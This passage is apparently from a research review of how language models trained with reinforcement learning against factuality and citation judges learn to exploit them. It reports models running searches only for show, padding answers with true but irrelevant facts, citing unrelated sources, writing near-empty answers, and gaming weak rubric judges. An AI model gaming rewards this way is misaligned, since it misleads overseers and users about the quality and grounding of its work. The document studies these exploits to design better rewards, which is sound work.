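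Naboulsi therefore had a language model with web search recheck every citation the program had not confirmed. Agreement rose to 96%, but calling every citation real would already have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the combined method scored 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real.

The databases also made the opposite error, confirming citations that were fabricated. The original plan accepted any work they confirmed, but when Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand, 8 were fabrications. This can happen when a reference includes a genuine identifier that belongs to a different work. The searching judge then rechecked 6,852 confirmed citations and rejected 27% of them. The larger of the two figures for the length comparison includes this correction. The error most affected answers to the prompt asking for citations, so the uncorrected analysis understated that prompt's effect.

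The judge changed partway through the study. The share of verdicts it gave without any checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share of citations it called fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, though the mix of citations had hardly changed. On questions with well-known answers, the share of citations it confirmed as real fell from 66% to 55%. Naboulsi takes this drop as a sign that the judge was failing to find real works and calling them fabricated.

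A fault in the search would count against honest answers, which is a serious risk for any score that penalises invented references. In this case the cause is less certain. The judge later went back to checking as much as before, but the share it called fabricated stayed at 49.8%. When it rechecked 112 of the "fabricated" verdicts from when it was checking less, it changed only 3 to "real".

The shift did not differ detectably between stages of training, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in fabrication. The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the change, particularly because one person, Naboulsi, assigned all the human labels.

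### Searches for show

An agent can also look well researched by running searches that contribute nothing to its answer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this "tool-call hacking". They trace it to a common way of rewarding research agents in training:

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer.

R_format rewards writing searches and answers in the required form, R_answer rewards a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither reward depends on whether the agent used what it found. An agent that has memorized the answer can run a search, ignore the results and get the full reward.

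Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a larger set of tools. After retraining, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches, and only 3.2% opened pages to read them. It was less accurate than the original version, which had fewer tools, on five of seven sets of questions. But relying on one tool does not prove that an agent ignores the results, since web search may often be the best choice.

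In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the search results with the single word "content" and left the surrounding structure in place. In the example they print, DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found the information it had searched for. They write that it often did this but do not give a rate.

The proposed remedy, Proof-of-Use, makes the agent state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if they were, list the identifiers of the results it is using. The basic citation reward is +1 if this statement has the right format, is consistent and lists only identifiers that the search returned, and −1 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on the content of the results, so an agent could earn +1 every time by calling the results helpful and citing the first one without reading it.

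A second reward therefore tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. Let q be the probability that the agent gives to "helpful" when it sees the real results, and q′ the probability after the researchers have altered them. The reward is

s · (q′ − q).

If the agent called the results helpful, the researchers replace the ones it cited with text on an unrelated topic and set s to −1. An agent whose probability then falls from 0.9 to 0.2 gets a reward of 0.7, and one whose probability does not change gets none. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the researchers replace one of them with a machine-written passage relevant to the question and set s to +1, so the agent is rewarded for becoming more confident.

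This test is much harder to satisfy than a format check, but an agent could still do well without using any fact in the passage. Both alterations change the topic of the text, so the agent could simply recognise whether a passage is about the right subject. In the second case, the agent gets a higher reward for finding the added passage helpful, even though the passage may be false. The test also measures only the agent's verdict on the evidence, not whether its later reasoning or answer would change.

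For a third reward, a judge checks whether the cited evidence supports the final answer. This reward is weighted most early in training, and the weight shifts to a reward for correct answers as the agent improves.

The resulting agent was more accurate than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven sets of questions, by 4 to 11 points according to a language-model judge. An irrelevant tool also hurt its accuracy less. On one set of biomedical questions, adding such a tool lowered its score from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8. When the new agent's search results contained only the word "content", it wrote that they were no help and that it would try another tool.

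The new rewards may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent first learned from demonstrations by GPT-5, which DeepResearcher did not. However, an agent trained only on those demonstrations scored far lower. Better accuracy is also indirect evidence that an agent has stopped searching only for the sake of appearance, and Ma and colleagues do not report how often its final answers change when the evidence changes. Their tests of the separate rewards suggest that checking content was essential, because training became unstable and often collapsed without the reward for answers that the evidence supports.

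## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that checks sources?

Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever scores well. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the model learns to write answers that benefit from it.

The agents that ran searches only for show were trained with rewards that ignored what the searches found. A reward that checks the evidence removes that weakness but creates others, which depend on how it counts claims and citations.

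Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and a judge scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer that scores 0.8 more likely if the group averages 0.6, and less likely if the group averages 0.9. A judge's errors therefore do harm mainly when they favour some answers over others, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged.

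### Meta's reward for factual answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (August 2025, revised July 2026), Meta trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write long factual answers from memory. VeriScore checked the answers, and Meta ran VeriScore's steps in parallel so that each check took less than five seconds.

Meta reports that rewarding a model for factual precision alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well caused a different problem. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but almost none of it was about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

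Meta's final reward has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight given to detail, and μ sets the weight given to beating the reference. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose one answer has 5 supported claims out of 5 and another has 40 out of 50. Precision alone favours the short answer, by 1 to 0.8. Adding 1 to T, which prevents division by zero, narrows the gap to 0.83 against 0.78. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the detail term adds 0.18 to the short answer and 0.37 to the long one. The long answer then scores higher, at 1.16 to 1.01, despite its ten unsupported claims. The two would tie at a λ of about 0.026.

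The last term can also reverse the order of the two answers, even when λ is 0. With μ at 0.1, beating the reference adds 0.1, twice the 0.05 gap between them.

Meta trained models with several combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
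|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, reference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Meta found that this model had inflated both precision and detail by adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The same padding raised scores in static tests, but here the model learned it from the reward.

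Meta's headline results come from the model trained on precision and the comparison with a reference, without the detail term (λ = 0). Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell by 23.1 percentage points, and it made 23% more supported claims. When Meta raised λ to 0.1, the value that lets the longer answer win in the example, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but GPT-4o preferred the original's answers more than half the time.

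The table also shows that training on precision alone reduced the total number of claims only from 45.6 to 40.1, while the number of supported claims rose, which complicates the account of shrinking answers. Dividing by T + 1 may have limited the drop, since an answer whose only claim is correct gets just 0.5, while one with 40 claims, all correct, gets 0.98.

The loss of detail is clearer in an earlier stage of training, when Meta had the model imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Meta also tried training on pairs of more and less precise answers of similar length. Precision reached 67.8%, almost as high as the headline model's, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

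### Is the original VeriScore an independent test?

Meta trained the model with its fast version of VeriScore and used the original version for the final scores. The fast version prompts Llama-3.3-70B to extract and check claims, while the original uses two smaller models fine-tuned for these tasks. Meta calls the model's improvement when scored by the original version "partial evidence" that the model had not simply adapted to one judge.

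Switching models should expose tricks that work only on Llama-3.3-70B. But both versions follow the same procedure, so a misleading snippet or filler can get past both. No human checked the answers, because of the cost. Meta acknowledges that a model trained against VeriScore might learn to suit VeriScore's quirks.

A calculation with invented error rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of true claims and passes 20% of false ones. A measured precision of 45% then means that about 36% of the claims are true. If that share stayed the same, the judge would have to pass 56% of false claims to produce the measured 68.1%. That would be a very large change, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, but the true gain could be much smaller than the measured one.

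GPT-4o's comparisons are more independent of VeriScore, and Meta used a different model for the comparisons in training. But GPT-4o judged the answers without searching, so it could detect irrelevance more easily than false claims about obscure subjects.

On Factory-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, the model's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, while DeepSeek V3, a model more than 80 times as large, scored 22.3%. The average number of supported claims also rose, from 7.8 to 20.2. The model could not search, and its only feedback was a score for each answer, so it probably improved mainly by stating different facts. This is useful if it leaves out claims it would be likely to get wrong. But Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers, so some of the new facts may have been irrelevant.

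### Punishing only contradictions

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues turned their contradiction-only judge into a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 0 for an answer with any contradiction and 1 for any other answer, including "I don't know".

The researchers collected the documents before training by searching Google with an existing answer to each question and saving up to ten pages. During training, a program picks the eight passages from these pages that best match the model's answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them. In their tests, this was two to four times as fast as the VeriScore reward because it does not split the answer into claims.

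Padding an answer with true statements does not help under this rule, because they can't make up for a contradicted one. Suppose an answer has ten false claims, and the passages have an independent 20% chance of contradicting each one. The answer then passes with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the reward were instead the share of claims that the passages do not contradict, the same answer would get at least 0.8 on average.

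Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 and compared their reward with one based on VeriScore. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses a language model to compare answers to general requests, with a correction for length:

| Model | Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
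| Qwen3-8B | Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

For long answers from the larger model, the two rewards reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts, but only the binary reward preserved the quality of the answers. The model trained on VeriScore learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to replace informative details with trivially true generalizations.

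The experiment does not quite test Meta's full method. Its VeriScore reward appears to have lacked Meta's comparison with a reference answer, which raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in Meta's own experiments. Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the loss of quality, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000.

The binary reward made the larger model more selective. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it did as well as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

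### When the search finds nothing

The binary reward doesn't penalize a made-up claim if the retrieved documents don't mention it. Many such claims may go unpenalized, because the documents come from a search based on an existing answer and may contain little about subjects that answer leaves out.

Chen and colleagues left out questions for which they found fewer than three documents. This keeps some of the searches with the fewest results out of training, but the model then gets no direct training on the subjects with the least coverage.

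GRPO limits the harm from a search that finds nothing relevant. If the passages are irrelevant to all eight answers in a group, every answer gets a reward of 1 and training favours none of them. An answer with an invented claim gains an advantage only when the judge gives a lower score to other answers to the same question. If seven answers give a date that a page contradicts, and the eighth leaves out the date but invents an award that no page contradicts, training makes the eighth more likely.

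The biography results suggest that the model did not switch to inventions of this sort. The final evaluation counted a claim as an error if the evidence did not support it, even if nothing contradicted it. Under that stricter rule, the average number of errors per biography fell from about 21 to 5. The model may still invent claims about subjects with so little coverage that they never appear in such tests.

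Chen and colleagues also saw models exploit several variants of the reward. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model wrote more correct but less relevant statements. When they had the same judge rate the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the judge favoured.

Even the binary reward led to very short answers when the training objective's penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very little, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. (The main run with the larger model used 0.001, so this test presumably involved the smaller one.) Keeping the answers informative therefore depended on the penalty, because the reward itself is as high for an empty answer as for a full and accurate one.

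### Rewarding a chain of citations

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, January 2026) introduces citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) for search agents. CaRR targets two shortcuts that a reward for correct answers allows: using only a few of the clues in a question, and reaching the right answer through an invented fact.

Suppose an agent is asked to name a footballer who later managed a club founded by railway workers and who was born in the same town as the architect of a museum that opened in 1931. The agent might look up the club's managers and guess one of them without identifying the architect. If the guess is right, the agent receives the full reward for a correct answer.

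CaRR first has a language model turn the question into short statements with blanks for the unknown people and things. A judge then credits a statement only if it passes three checks:

- The agent's final response names everyone and everything needed to fill its blanks.
- The pages that the response cites support the completed statement.
- A chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer.

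Let C be the share of statements that pass, and C_max the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. A wrong answer gets 0. A correct one gets

R = 0.7 + 0.3 · C/C_max.

The third check proved necessary in training. Without it, agents learned to satisfy statements with people and things unrelated to the answer. In the footballer example, an agent could name any museum that opened in 1931, along with its architect, and cite a page that confirms both. The citation would be genuine and the statement true, but neither would help identify the footballer. Removing this check lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 17.5% to 15.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts.

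Zhang and colleagues also count only the first 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't earn credit by citing everything it has seen. But the judge reads the cited pages together, so the reward doesn't depend on whether each citation is attached to the right sentence.

Across four search benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with CaRR was on average 5.1 points more accurate than one trained only on correct answers, and the 30-billion-parameter agent was 2.6 points more accurate. When the agents had twice as much room to search as in training, the gains rose to 8.0 and 6.0 points. These gains are stronger evidence than higher citation scores would be, because the benchmarks have known answers.

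With the larger search budget, rewarding only correct answers lowered the 30-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 20.5% to 18.9%, while training with CaRR raised it to 24.8%. On a set of questions that all three versions could solve, the agent cited an average of 3.8 pages before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after training on correct answers and 4.3 after training with CaRR. Of the about ten statements in each question, the three versions earned credit for 4.5, 4.0 and 5.2, so even the CaRR agent gave a connected, cited case for only about half.

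Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by hand on 10 search records and found that 95.1% of its 164 verdicts on citation support were right. But those records came from an agent that had not yet trained against the judge, so they don't show whether the judge remained accurate as the agent adapted to it.

CaRR also depends on having a known answer. When Zhang and colleagues also gave wrong answers credit for their citations, the smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell to 13.3%, below the 14.1% it had before reinforcement learning. Most research reports have no single correct answer, so this safeguard isn't available for them.

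### Rewarding citations in long reports

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. The main reward scores a report against a list of criteria. A language model writes the first criteria from search results and adds new ones as it compares the reports that the model produces. A smaller citation reward combines two measures:

R_cit = 0.6 · (average support score) + 0.4 · (share of citations that are valid).

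A citation is valid if its identifier matches something the agent retrieved. Each cited claim's support score is 2rp/(r + p), where r is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and p is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 otherwise. An uncited claim gets 1 if the judge decides it needs no citation.

This formula rewards weak citations. A claim scores 0.67 if its source is relevant but only partly supports it. If every claim in a report had a citation, and all the citations were valid but supported none of the claims, the report would still score 0.4. A separate search reward rises with the number of searches, up to three, regardless of how the agent uses the results.

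Shao and colleagues tested whether the citation reward was necessary by splitting one training run in two at step 650. They kept the reward in one branch, dropped it in the other, and trained both until step 1,300. The branch without the reward averaged 61.2 across four benchmarks, and the branch with it averaged 60.6. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the criteria, not the citation reward.

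This doesn't show that a citation reward is useless from the start, because both branches had trained with it for 650 steps. The results also don't include separate citation scores. However, citation precision and recall make up half the score on one of the four benchmarks, which covers scientific literature, and that score was almost the same in both branches (86.7 without the reward and 86.4 with it). Removing the reward is therefore unlikely to have caused a large drop in citation quality, unless gains in the other half of the score offset it.

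The main training run in *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some further evidence, because it also dropped the citation reward at step 650. The model's citation recall was 51.6% before reinforcement learning, 76.1% at step 1,000, 73.7% at step 1,900 and 71.6% in the final version. Citation precision rose from 65.3% to about 90% and stayed there. Most of the improvement thus lasted without the reward, although the slow decline in recall might mean that the model was losing the habit of citing sources.

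Shao and colleagues say that a model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, and that new criteria can identify and penalise this. They don't report how often it happened. In their experiments, a model trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating example reports earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. One possible reason is that it exploited the training judge, but the benchmarks also used different criteria and judges.

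### Weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a better judge is harder to exploit by training the same model against a weak and a strong judge. The judges read an answer to a medical or scientific question and mark which criteria on a list it meets. They don't search, so the study can't measure retrieval errors, but it shows how a judge's other errors grow during training.

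The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, which took no part in training, provided the reference verdicts. On answers from the model before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of the medical criteria and 5.5% of the scientific ones.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

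| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weak judge, most of what the model was newly rewarded for was wrong, according to the panel. The 10.3% and the 65% have different denominators, so they don't show a sixfold rise in the error rate. But a judge's error rate on ordinary answers can greatly understate how many of its errors a model will learn to exploit. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with the weak medical judge.

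The harm also showed up on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained against the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end. The weak judge's scores couldn't be used to decide when to stop training, because they kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off.

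Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met the criterion only in part. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as text on the same topic. Citation judges make similar errors when they accept partial support or a page that is merely on topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

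The strong judge did not solve the problem, because the criteria were incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when it compared answers using the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared them without the criteria. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

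Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because of what the criteria rewarded. About 90% of the criteria's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. This evidence is correlational, since they did not retrain a model with differently balanced criteria.

Criteria written from documents may help a judge notice false facts. Zhu and colleagues collect documents on a topic first, then write both the question and the criteria from them. To test these criteria, they replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with false ones. The judge failed to score the original above the altered version in 6.1% of cases with their criteria, compared with 13.2% with criteria that a model wrote from the question and a search. But the researchers planted these errors themselves, so the test doesn't show which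 errors a model would learn to make. Each question also has only about four factual criteria, so the judge could miss a false statement that they don't cover.

### Which exploits have appeared in training?

Most of the exploits that researchers have seen in training do not depend on a failed search. A true fact about immigration law has real support, and so does a citation for an irrelevant museum. The flaw was in the reward, which credited both without measuring whether they helped answer the question. Very short answers exploited the same kind of gap in Chen and colleagues' reward.

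Static tests show that a judge using search can misread a snippet, merge two people with the same name, accept an overstated claim or rely on an outdated page. The training results above do not separate these errors from correct verdicts, so the idea that models learn to cause them remains an inference.

A model that writes from memory may find it hard to learn to exploit retrieval errors. In an answer with 50 claims, one false claim that the judge accepts adds only about 0.02 to the precision term of Meta's reward, and the model never learns which claim earned it. Adding general truths, by contrast, raises the score in almost any answer. A search agent can exploit retrieval errors more easily, because it sees many of the pages that the judge will see and chooses which of them to cite.

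Such exploits would also be harder to notice than padding. A reader can see that an answer has drifted to immigration law, but a false claim that a search wrongly confirms would improve the score on any benchmark that uses a similar search. To detect the problem, people would have to check claims the judge passed before and after training, without relying on the judge's evidence, and see whether the share of false ones had grown.
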